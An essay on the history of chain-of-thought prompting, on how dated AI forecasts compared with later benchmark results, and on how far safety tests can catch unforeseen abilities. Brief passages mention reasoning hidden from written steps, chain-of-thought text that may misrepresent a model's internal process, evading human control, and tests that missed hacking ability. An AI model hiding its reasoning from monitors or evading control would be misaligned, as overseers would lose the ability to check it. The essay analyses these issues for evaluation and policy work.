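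Small changes to a prompt can make a large difference in measured performance. Reynolds and McDonell tested a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on translation from French to English. With OpenAI's zero-shot prompt, they got a BLEU score of 18.7. When they wrote just the names of the two languages, each followed by a colon, the score rose to 33.3, higher than the 27.9 they got with ten examples in OpenAI's format. But OpenAI had reported 38.3 with 64 examples, so the better zero-shot prompt did not fully replace examples.

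Reynolds and McDonell also suspected that GPT-3's poor results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, came partly from having to answer with its first token. If so, some of the "emergence" that researchers later reported on that test depended on how they asked the questions, as well as how they scored the answers.

Kojima and colleagues compared 16 phrases on the same problems. Several that asked for reasoning worked almost as well as "Let's think step by step", but "Let's think" alone scored 57.5%. "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8%, about the same as no phrase.

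Even experts could not always find a good prompt. When Wei and colleagues wanted a model to reverse a list of five items, two of them could not write worked examples that made it succeed, despite their best efforts. A third wrote examples that let the model do the task perfectly. Without those examples, the team might have reported that the model could not reverse a list.

Prompting a model to write out its steps does not always raise its score. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, it lowered the largest GPT-3 model's score from 79.5% to 73.5%. Extra training also complicates the comparison with 2020. Both 2022 papers used a later version of the 175-billion-parameter model than the players of 2020 had, one that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Kojima and colleagues reported large gains for the original GPT-3 too, so the extra training cannot explain the whole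 effect, but it probably made the famous numbers larger.

Elicitation gaps are a problem for forecasters as well as testers. Someone who had fitted a curve to the smaller GPT-3 models' answer-only scores, and correctly predicted 15.6% for the largest, would have missed two-thirds of what that model could do. Trying written steps on small models would have misled them further, since the steps lowered those models' scores. Wei and colleagues wrote that nobody could predict the technique's success just by extrapolating from small models. A forecaster could have measured how often small models got each step right and looked for a trend, but nobody seems to have tried this at the time.

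### Were the players' reports evidence?

The academics have a good claim to the credit. The players posted conversations that had gone well, and nobody knew how many had gone badly. The players did not compare their prompts with ordinary ones on the same set of questions, and it was hard to tell how much of the work the player had done. One reader of Robertson's post warned that people would share the cases where the human contribution was hardest to see, because those made GPT-3 look most impressive. Another reader pasted in Robertson's opening question and got a useless reply.

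AI Dungeon was also a poor way to test GPT-3. The company behind it had trained its model further on adventure stories. To stop people from using the game for free access to GPT-3, the company also had the older GPT-2 write the first reply to any custom prompt, so a player who gave up after that reply had not tested GPT-3.

Even the example that Reynolds and McDonell printed was not very convincing. They defined a function that multiplies a number by itself and asked GPT-3 to apply it twice to 3. The model wrote out its steps and answered 27, but the right answer is 81 (9 times 9). A sceptic who checked the arithmetic in 2021 would have had a fair reason to stop reading.

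Scientists should not have accepted the technique in 2020 on this evidence. The 2022 papers measured the size of the gain and its spread across tasks and models, and tested other explanations. But a result needs less evidence to be worth checking than to be accepted. By February 2021 there were several independent reports of the same effect, an explanation of why it should happen, and a sentence that anyone with access to GPT-3 could paste after a question to test the effect.

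Kojima and colleagues later tested the sentence from Reynolds and McDonell's paper by adding it after the MultiArith questions. The model got 72.2% right, compared with 17.7% without it, which was about nine-tenths of the gain from "Let's think step by step". The sentence had been in print for 15 months, and nobody had published a score for it. Kojima and colleagues used a newer model than Reynolds and McDonell had, so the result in early 2021 would probably have been lower, but even a much weaker effect would have been worth reporting.

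Kojima and colleagues described the earlier sentence as an example for one task. That seems ungenerous, because Reynolds and McDonell had used it on two unrelated problems and presented it as a general way to make a model write its own instructions. But Kojima and colleagues were right that Reynolds and McDonell had measured nothing.

Some recent accounts give the players too much credit. Alex Reisner, a staff writer at The Atlantic, published *How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI "Reasoning"* in April 2026. He summarises it as showing that the industry is "just copying a trick" from 2020. The players do seem to have been the first to get GPT-3 to reason in steps, and few academic papers acknowledge them. But Ling and colleagues' work on written steps is three years older, and a team that knew it could have arrived at the same prompt without hearing of AI Dungeon. Wei and colleagues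 name that line of research, together with few-shot prompting, as their starting point. The reports from 2020 also look more impressive in hindsight, as the warnings about Pearl Harbor did after the attack.

### Unread forecasts and unread findings

Branwen writes that the technique "was not predicted but discovered empirically after model release", and the record supports him. Ling and colleagues showed that written steps help a system trained on them, but they did not say that a general text predictor would produce such steps on request. Shwartz and others came closer in 2020, when they had models including GPT-2 answer commonsense questions by working through smaller ones, but each type of problem needed its own carefully written prompts. Neither group forecast that a model like GPT-3 would have this ability. A player who saw Holo solve a sum in July 2020 saw something nobody had predicted.

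It is harder to say whether anyone could have named it in advance. Researchers already knew that models answering in one pass have trouble with multi-step problems, and some had designed special networks to get around this. They also knew that a language model reads its own output. Hindsight may be the only reason that using this output as scratch paper now seems a short step from there.

Researchers who first came across chain-of-thought prompting in 2022 were surprised in a different way, because the technique had already been discovered and they had not read about it. Thousands of people were already using a model with this ability, and written reports of it were freely available.

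A reader told in 2021 that GPT-3 solves arithmetic problems better in steps could have checked this in an afternoon, whereas a reader of a forecast had to judge which arguments to trust. An ability already in use is also more urgent than one that might arrive, because anyone who has found it can use it for good or ill while the developer's own tests still don't detect it.

Wei and colleagues cited Reynolds and McDonell's paper, but only as evidence that scores vary with the wording of a prompt. The paper was therefore presumably not "unread" in the literal sense, and someone on the team either overlooked the passage on steps or thought it unimportant. Reynolds and McDonell had noted that most good prompting methods were circulating on blogs and social media, where academics had little reason to search and nothing they could easily cite.

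In an online debate soon after ChatGPT came out, participants also disagreed about who had known of the technique. One claimed that it had taken years to spread beyond a small circle around AI Dungeon, and that the delay had slowed progress considerably. Another answered that people at AI companies had discussed it many times, that anyone who wants a model to do maths will try it, and that it became popular only when models were good enough to benefit. The results by model size fit the second account fairly well, since few researchers outside large companies had a model big enough to show the effect. Neither participant produced a document from 2020 or 2021. If company documents from those years do discuss the technique, developers knew of the finding even though the public and most academics did not.

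Branwen has a stake in this story too. He had highlighted the players' discovery on his page about GPT-3, so it reflects well on him if academics kept rediscovering it. The dates of the posts and papers confirm his account of who published first, but they can't show who learned from whom.

### Training models to reason

OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. Users could watch it work on a competition maths problem for several seconds before it replied. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed early in 2025 with R1, whose weights anyone could download. *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024* (2026), a blog essay, disputes the conclusion many people drew, that models had learned to reason almost overnight. It describes a four-year development that began with prompts asking models to write out their steps.

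Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out steps without changing the model itself. Newer models learn to write steps in post-training. The developer gives the model many problems whose answers a computer can check, such as maths and programming puzzles, and rewards it for correct answers. Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who wrote that this became a major new stage of training in 2025. He said the models "spontaneously develop" strategies that look like reasoning, such as breaking a problem into smaller calculations and going back over earlier work.

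Once people knew that written steps helped, training models to produce them was an obvious next idea. Researchers published versions of it well before o1. Nye and colleagues did it with scratchpads in 2021. In 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues had a model write its own steps, kept mainly those that led to correct answers, and trained it further on them. Wei and colleagues thought that paying people to write enough worked solutions might be too expensive, but that generating them artificially could solve the problem. Branwen wrote that by 2023 it was standard to train models on such material, that this had produced large gains, and that the limits of having models train themselves were unknown.

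That is at least an ability forecast. Anyone who had read these authors by 2023 should have expected companies to train models to reason. But none of them said when such a model would appear or how well it would do on a named test. "Unknown" limits could have meant a modest improvement or an enormous one.

Informed people also disagreed about how much there was to gain. The participant who thought AI companies had always known about written steps also asked what significant improvement had come from training models to produce them, and pointed out that ChatGPT and two well-known programming systems did not rely on such training. The question was reasonable at the time, but significant improvement did come with o1 and its successors. This suggests that the size of the gain surprised some people who had known about the method for years.

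By 2026 reasoning models were more accurate on reasoning tasks than ordinary language models, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026). In it, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell accepts that training models to write a chain of thought makes them more accurate, but warns that the text may not accurately describe what happens inside the model.

In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets a model do some of its reasoning outside the usual sequence of written steps.

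Branwen had suggested that models like GPT-3 needed written steps because they had no internal memory to carry from one token to the next, and so had to reuse their own output. A reader who accepted this could have expected developers to look for ways to let models compute more internally. But the reader could not have predicted from it when developers would succeed, or how much a model could then do without writing out its steps.

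## Dated forecasts of AI progress against the outcomes

Since 2021, researchers have organised contests, surveys and panels in which people forecast what AI will be able to do by a stated date. Enough of those dates have passed to compare many of the forecasts with what happened. These forecasts are the clearest evidence of foresight because people recorded them before the outcomes, so readers don't have to rely on anyone's memory. When organisers publish every answer, readers can also see the misses.

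### Mathematics tests, 2021 to 2025

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, published the forecasts from a contest he had commissioned. One question was about MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected a score of 12.7% by June 2022, but the best model reached about 50%. Steinhardt said his own guess would have been lower than theirs.

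The forecasters expected models to score above 50% on such problems by 2025, which Steinhardt had found surprisingly high, but their forecast was about three years too late. Chain-of-thought prompting explains part of the error. Google's Minerva, the model that scored 50%, wrote out its steps before answering, a technique that Jason Wei and colleagues published five months after Steinhardt published the forecasts. In the same contest, however, models did worse than expected at resisting deliberately misleading images.

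In 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were specialists in fields such as AI and climate, and others were superforecasters, people with the best records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The organisers later scored the first 38 questions to settle. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the scores and, for four AI results, the probability that each group had given to what happened.

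| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the mathematical olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters had given the olympiad result a probability of about 2% (5.4 bits of surprisal). Specialists had given it 8.6% (3.5 bits), close to the 8% Paul Christiano gave in his bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky.

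These forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, so their success does not show that a trend line would have predicted the AI scores.

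### Forecasts for 2025

In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Dean and Lifland (2025) describe a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress over the coming year. A year later, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared the median answers with the results.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
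| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

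These forecasters did much better than those in the earlier contests. They were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, somewhat too high on one and too low on two. But while the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, so forecasting 40% was much easier for people who answered after that.

The respondents were also unusual. The organisers recruited them mainly through the social network X and a newsletter about AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. But those respondents predicted benchmark results no more accurately than the ones who expected this to happen later.

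On Cybench the median forecast was 20 points too low. Some respondents had pointed to the difficulty of the tasks but had not extrapolated the trend in scores. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores, because these might suggest that their models were dangerous. By the time people reacted to Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills in April 2026, forecasters had already underestimated a year of progress in that field, although they had named the ability and forecast a score for it.

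### The expert panel and Todd's review

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying computer scientists, economists and other specialists about AI every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The panel has over 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The same people answer over time, so the institute can follow how their views change. In 2026 it asked them again about a question from the first wave (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*).

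Bengio and colleagues report that the panel's experts gave an even chance of AI reaching 55% on FrontierMath by 2027 and 75% by 2030. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, joined the panel in August 2025 and later graded his own answers. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) says he forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, almost the level he expected in 2030.

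The 421 respondents to the earlier survey forecast a score of 40% for the end of 2025. At least seven months later, Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026. Well-informed people disagreed by more than a year about a single test. The survey respondents were right about this test, but a reader in mid-2025 had no settled results to show whom to trust.

The other forecasts in Todd's review also mostly underestimated progress. He expected models to score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026, and they reached 53% a year before that. Most superforecasters were more cautious. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, only the most optimistic quarter of them expected models to score at least 60% on the test's hard problems by 2030.

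Panel members also forecast time horizons, the research group METR's measure of how long a task AI can manage. A model has an 80% time horizon of three hours if it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert three hours. Most panel members expected models to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and models reached it in April. Todd had forecast six hours, which seemed on track in October.

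Todd's explanation is that progress had sped up in 2024 and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one. The faster rate continued. He has some stake in the conclusion that people underestimate AI, because he had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility. But he counts his own misses, and the panel's questions are on record.

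Forecasters who corrected for this still fell behind. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, came third among the 421 people in the 2025 survey. In January 2026 she forecast a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would exceed about 15 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that the long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours, and that she raised her forecast above it in case progress had sped up.

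Seven weeks later she called her forecast much too conservative. The best model's estimated horizon had risen from about five hours to about 12 in two and a half months. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, ranging from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model. Without suitable tests, even a correct forecast of the trend may be impossible to confirm.

Organisers can also misreport a forecast. The institute once asked its panel to guess what share of members would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly. The average guess was 23%, which the institute first published as the probability of rapid progress. But a member could think rapid progress very unlikely and still expect a quarter of the panel to report it. The institute changed the wording after a critic objected, according to a reader's comment on *Introducing LEAP*.

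### Forecasts that were too high or about right

Well-known people have often overestimated AI progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent predictions, and by September 2026 it counted one success, the olympiad gold medal, among the five that had settled. The failures included Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site's editors choose the "loudest" predictions, so their list probably contains more exaggeration than forecasts in general.

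They also mark Dario Amodei's March 2025 forecast that AI would write 90% of code within six months as missed. A commentator in *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress* calls it "definitively false". Amodei defended the forecast by saying it had come true at Anthropic, but when pressed he said this applied to many teams, not all, according to *How I hope the EA community will respond*. He may have been right about Anthropic, but anyone who planned for the whole software industry to change by September 2025 would have been badly wrong.

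Todd found that company leaders were the only group who were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. He estimated that things they expected in six months took six to 18 months. This is a rough rule made in hindsight, and it doesn't cover everyone. For example, Musk forecast a level of ability that models still did not clearly have a year later.

The best-known detailed forecast of rapid AI progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. It describes AI systems automating their own development and becoming far more capable than humans during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that actual progress was about 65% as fast as forecast. Preliminary data in July raised the figure to about 75%. At that pace, a year of progress in the scenario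 takes 16 months.

They could have chosen a more flattering figure, since averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75% in February. The scenario was too cautious about revenue. It put the largest AI company's annualized revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion, according to Todd.

Forecasts of the wider economy have been more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on economic output or employment by late 2026, and Todd found none. Panel members expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims about AI, predicted that by the end of 2025 no single system would manage more than four tasks on a list he had drawn up with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. *2025 in AI predictions* judges him correct.

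The forecasts therefore erred in both directions. Forecasters mostly underestimated test scores and AI companies' revenue. Company leaders expected too much too soon, and people who expected little change in the economy were roughly right. People seem to underestimate AI if one looks only at the benchmark forecasts, and to overestimate it if one looks only at the Ledger.

### Backtests and the shape of a score

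Forecasters might have done better if they had extended past results more carefully. Researchers can check this with a backtest. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho, Denain and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, presents a method that can be backtested. The method combines 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of ability.

They gave each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

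score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. As ability increases, the score rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears 100%.

Ho and colleagues found that the best models had gained about 0.55 units of ability a year. Suppose a benchmark has a slope of 4 and the best model is 1.1 units below its difficulty, so the model scores 1%. If ability grows by 0.55 units a year, the best score will be 10% after one year, 50% after two and 90% after three. A forecaster who saw the rise from 1% to 10% and expected another nine points would predict 19% for the second year instead of 50%. Todd said he had made this kind of mistake by treating a rise from 2% to 4% as small.

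FrontierMath seems to fit the curve well, but only from one of two starting scores that were reasonable at the time. The score rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025. The same growth along the curve in 2026 would have brought it to 96% by the end of the year, close to the 94% that models had reached by September. If the forecaster had instead started from o3's score of 24%, announced in the same month as many people answered the survey, the same method would have given only 60%. Forecasters could not have known which starting score would work better until they saw the outcome.

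Ho and colleagues also asked what their trend line would have predicted from the beginning of September 2024. They deliberately chose the worst date for their method, just before reasoning models arrived. The line would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year, probably because of these models. Every model that set a new record on their scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

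Looking back over the whole series, they found that the rate of progress nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. They treated this finding with caution because their method also detected a change of speed in 38% of tests on artificial data that had none.

A trend forecast can thus be only modestly wrong even when a new technique arrives, since ability on the combined scale didn't rise far above the trend line. However, the forecast doesn't predict which technique will arrive.

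The backtest may also have used some later information. The scale depends on scores that Ho and colleagues had collected by late 2025, and they describe extending the trend from September 2024, not rebuilding the scale from scores available then. A person who had really tried this in 2024 might have placed the same models slightly differently. Leaks of this kind are hard to avoid, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives several examples:

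- **Searches.** Researchers who limit a search engine to pages from before 2020 and enter "jan 6" still get results about American politics, although the date became associated with politics only in January 2021.
- **Choice of questions.** When researchers write questions from old news reports, they ask about things that happened. One such question was whether a body would turn up in a rubbish bin on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have asked beforehand.
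- **Knowledge inside the model.** One OpenAI model denied knowing of events after October 2023. When testers told it that its knowledge ran to November 2023, it described a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents that month, though it may have guessed from earlier reports.

These leaks matter more now that AI systems make forecasts too. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on Astral Codex Ten, extended a trend in forecasting scores and projected that AI would match the best humans in about six months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026 several systems had probably matched superforecasters on the institute's own set of questions. A researcher could ask such a system what it would have predicted in 2018 about AI, but its training text describes GPT-3, which was released in 2020.

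### The open problems of 2026

Forecasters could extrapolate from past scores on benchmarks, but they had much less to go on when organisers asked when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics. The best-known open problems are the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each. One is to determine whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, always have smooth solutions.

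OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September 2026. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), as many as 10,000 AI agents worked on it together, at a cost of many millions of dollars. A week later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal publicly complained of a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and mathematics, Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*. In November, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and, like Navier–Stokes, is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Brune and van Erven (2026) list it in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* as the latest of several long-standing problems that AI helped to resolve.

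Several people and groups had put dates or probabilities on AI solving a Millennium problem.

| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | Median date of about 2054 for a problem of this kind |
| 17 forecasters on the website Metaculus | Median of December 2035, and 26.5% before 2030 |
| Experts on the panel, 2025 | A quarter gave 30% or less by 2040, and a quarter gave 81% or more |
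| Benjamin Todd, 2025 | 7% by December 2027 |
| Aidan McLau, an AI researcher | 60% during 2025 |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, January 2025 | Within "a year or year and a half" |

The first figure comes from a survey that has been run four times since 2016, and its organisers defend its method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The median researcher was wrong by about 28 years. Todd gives only the median, so we can't tell what probability researchers gave to 2026. But a researcher who assumed a constant annual chance, adding up to 50% after 30 years, would have given about 4% to a solution within 21 months, and the announcement would have carried 4.7 bits of surprise.

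Surveys like this may not record settled beliefs. In the same organisers' surveys, the median forecast for when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers moved from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 a year later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports this shift and notes that answers change considerably with the wording. A researcher who typed 2054 may have meant only "not soon". Even that vaguer forecast was wrong, and it came from people who had published at leading AI conferences.

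Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) is a stricter question. It requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Publication can take years, so the question could stay open long after the mathematics is done, which explains part of the gap between 2035 and 2026.

Scoring forecasts against a deadline can also favor the less informative forecaster. On a separate question by clearthis and Caracoa, *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, 73 forecasters correctly put the chance of a solution before July 2025 at only 1%. McLau gave 60% for 2025 and missed by a little over eight months. He would have scored worse than the median AI researcher on a question about 2025 alone, but his forecast was a better guide to whether AI was close to solving such a problem.

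### Late, or not imagined at all

Every forecast in this record concerns an ability that someone had already named. The forecasters' errors on MATH, the olympiad, FrontierMath and the Millennium problems were about timing. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have named AI solving a Millennium problem as a sign that it was time to panic, though they thought it was far away.

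Forecasting contests are poorly suited to finding failures of imagination, because someone has to write the question first. The closest example in the 2025 survey is a question about whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological and chemical weapons from "medium" to "high". Respondents gave this a 30% chance, and it happened. Many were thinking about whether models could invent a truly new threat, and argued that they would struggle to. But OpenAI's definition of "high" also covered a model that gave much better help to people with only basic training, and Epoch AI concluded that respondents had underestimated this possibility.

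On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems at once. Two days later, in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens wrote that he had thought one of them, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, was "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found that a favourite technique of his, which he had used in a paper on geometry, appeared in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The survey organisers had asked when AI would solve one famous problem, but had not asked anyone to forecast how many it might solve in a month.

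Some people had expected something like OpenAI's release. In May 2026, after AI disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, a mathematician bet in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that progress would not stall. He expected AI to soon solve many problems that people could not "explain away as easier than expected with hindsight". This was a forecast about ability, and "soon" and "many" are too vague to test, but it came five months before OpenAI's release. Todd also credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with a similar forecast in July 2025, which Marcus had called "pure fantasy".

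Of these cases, the Millennium problem comes closest to a real surprise. The lowest recorded probability was the superforecasters' 2.3% for the olympiad gold medal, but specialists gave it almost four times that, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. On the Millennium problem, even the AI researchers were wrong by decades. Todd, who expected faster progress than most of the panel, gave it a 7% chance with 15 months left.

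Hassabis's remark is the main evidence against calling the solution a surprise. In January 2025 he said that DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, which turned out to be Navier–Stokes. OpenAI solved it 20 months later, two months after the end of the range he gave. Panel members who gave high probabilities often cited his remark, while those who gave low ones mostly left it out or dismissed it as company publicity. The solution surprised the second group partly because they had disregarded his forecast.

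Their scepticism was reasonable, because Musk and Altman had made confident forecasts for 2025 that failed, and nobody outside DeepMind could inspect the work behind Hassabis's claim. Hassabis also named the right problem but the wrong company, so his knowledge of DeepMind's own project may have had little to do with why the forecast nearly came true.

Aaronson complains that people who once denied AI could do such things now say no one ever denied it. In this case, their earlier answers were recorded. Half of the AI researchers who answered the question in December 2024 chose a date of about 2054 or later.

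## From unforeseen abilities to the limits of safety testing

Safety testers depend on foresight as much as forecasting contests do, because somebody has to think of a danger before anyone can write a test for it. Many people conclude that passing a safety test proves little. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. New models gain dangerous abilities that nobody foresaw.
2. A fixed list of tests covers only the dangers that its authors foresaw.
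3. Therefore a model that passes every test on the list may still be dangerous, so passing gives little assurance.

Anderljung and colleagues gave this argument its strongest form in 2023, partly because they did not rely on failed prediction alone. They also worried that tests may miss some abilities and that a developer may not know every harm its safeguards have to prevent. A dangerous ability may also be discovered too late to withdraw the model. Meta let approved researchers download its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted the weights on several websites, where Meta could no longer take them back.

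### Testing the premises

The sudden gains that Anderljung and colleagues cited were in modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, none of them dangerous. As examples of dangerous abilities, they listed helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, spreading tailored disinformation, attacking computer systems and evading human control. That list was itself a forecast of abilities. Nobody can list unforeseen dangers in advance, so the first premise has to rest on the analogy that dangerous abilities will probably surprise people because harmless ones did.

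The analogy is reasonable because the same skill can be harmless or dangerous. A model that is good at finding faults in a program can help repair it or attack it. But many harmless abilities were surprising because few people had read the relevant findings, or because tests could not detect gradual progress. If dangerous abilities resemble harmless ones, many of them will also have left signs that somebody could have noticed.

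The argument needs only the premise that new models have dangerous abilities their testers miss, not that nobody foresaw them. A tester who has not read a forecast will miss the ability just as surely as if no forecast existed. There is some evidence for the weaker premise. Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders reportedly drew more hacking ability out of some models than pre-release tests had measured, by adding software that helps a model work through a task. Testers were already checking for hacking, so the problem was drawing out the models' full ability.

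The second premise is true of any fixed list, but testers can also look for dangers that are not listed. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Markus Anderljung, who led the 2023 paper, was a vice-chair of the groups that drafted the Code's safety chapter. Developers who sign the Code commit to testing specified risks and to searching for others, using reports of incidents and near misses. They also commit to open-ended testing for "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter as covering "a range of foreseeable harms", but that description omits the open-ended testing. However, a small team with a few weeks can try only a tiny fraction of what millions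 of users will try.

A pass gives more assurance when the list covers more of the danger and the tests are better at catching listed abilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous ability on the list and a separate 2% chance of having one that nobody listed. Before testing, the chance that it is dangerous is about 12%. If the tests catch 90% of listed abilities and the model passes, the chance falls to about 3%, and most of the remaining risk comes from unlisted abilities. If the tests catch only half of listed abilities, a pass lowers the chance only to about 7%, and most of the remaining risk comes from listed abilities that the tests missed.

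Passing can therefore give substantial assurance, contrary to the third step of the argument. The weak point is the 2%, because nobody can measure the chance of an ability that nobody has named. A pass should give little assurance to someone who thinks the chance is 20%.

### A remedy for each kind of surprise

How developers should respond to missed abilities depends on why people missed them. If testers missed an ability because they had not read a published forecast of it, the developer can search for such forecasts and add tests for the abilities they name. Under the Code, developers gather information through literature reviews, expert panels and forecasts of general trends such as the use of computing power, but these trend forecasts do not name abilities.

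The European Commission's Code also asks developers to define measurable tiers for each main type of risk, based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Developers then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution and can draw on surveys or forecasts made with other developers, but the developer has to explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

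This is a dated forecast, since it names a level of ability and a time. But a developer could choose a range so wide that it can hardly be wrong, and the duty covers only risks with defined tiers. Developers must send these estimates to the EU's AI Office within five business days of confirming the document that contains them. Outsiders can learn from the estimates and check their accuracy only if someone publishes them.

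If the ability had already turned up in an existing model, the remedy is to keep testing after release. Players of a fantasy game were the first to get GPT-3 to reason in steps, and they wrote about it on message boards. The Code's examples of monitoring after release include watching public forums and social media, and rewarding people who report problems. Developers also commit to giving independent testers free access to their models, including the version with the fewest safeguards.

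Retesting also catches the developer's own improvements to a model. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced it, and later received a newer version. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newer version completed both of AISI's simulated attacks on small corporate networks, including one that no model had completed before.

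When the way a capability is scored makes it seem to appear suddenly, testers need finer scores. One of AISI's simulated attacks has 32 steps, and the institute reports how many of them a model completes on average. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of export controls on AI, cites a March 2026 report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that the best public models went from almost no progress on a simulated attack of this kind to completing more than half of it over 18 months. A pass-or-fail test would have recorded only failures during that time, and the first success would have looked like a jump. Risk tiers are pass-or-fail measures too, so a developer that reports only the tier hides how close its model is to the next one.

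Genuine surprises call for precautions that don't depend on predicting them. Under the European Commission's Code, developers add a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for later improvements in the model, tests that failed to bring out its full ability, and the past accuracy of similar assessments. Developers can also release a model in stages, starting with vetted users and holding back the weights. If a risk becomes unacceptable, they must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. The Commission can also enforce the Act's rules, and its powers to order recalls and demand access to models began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

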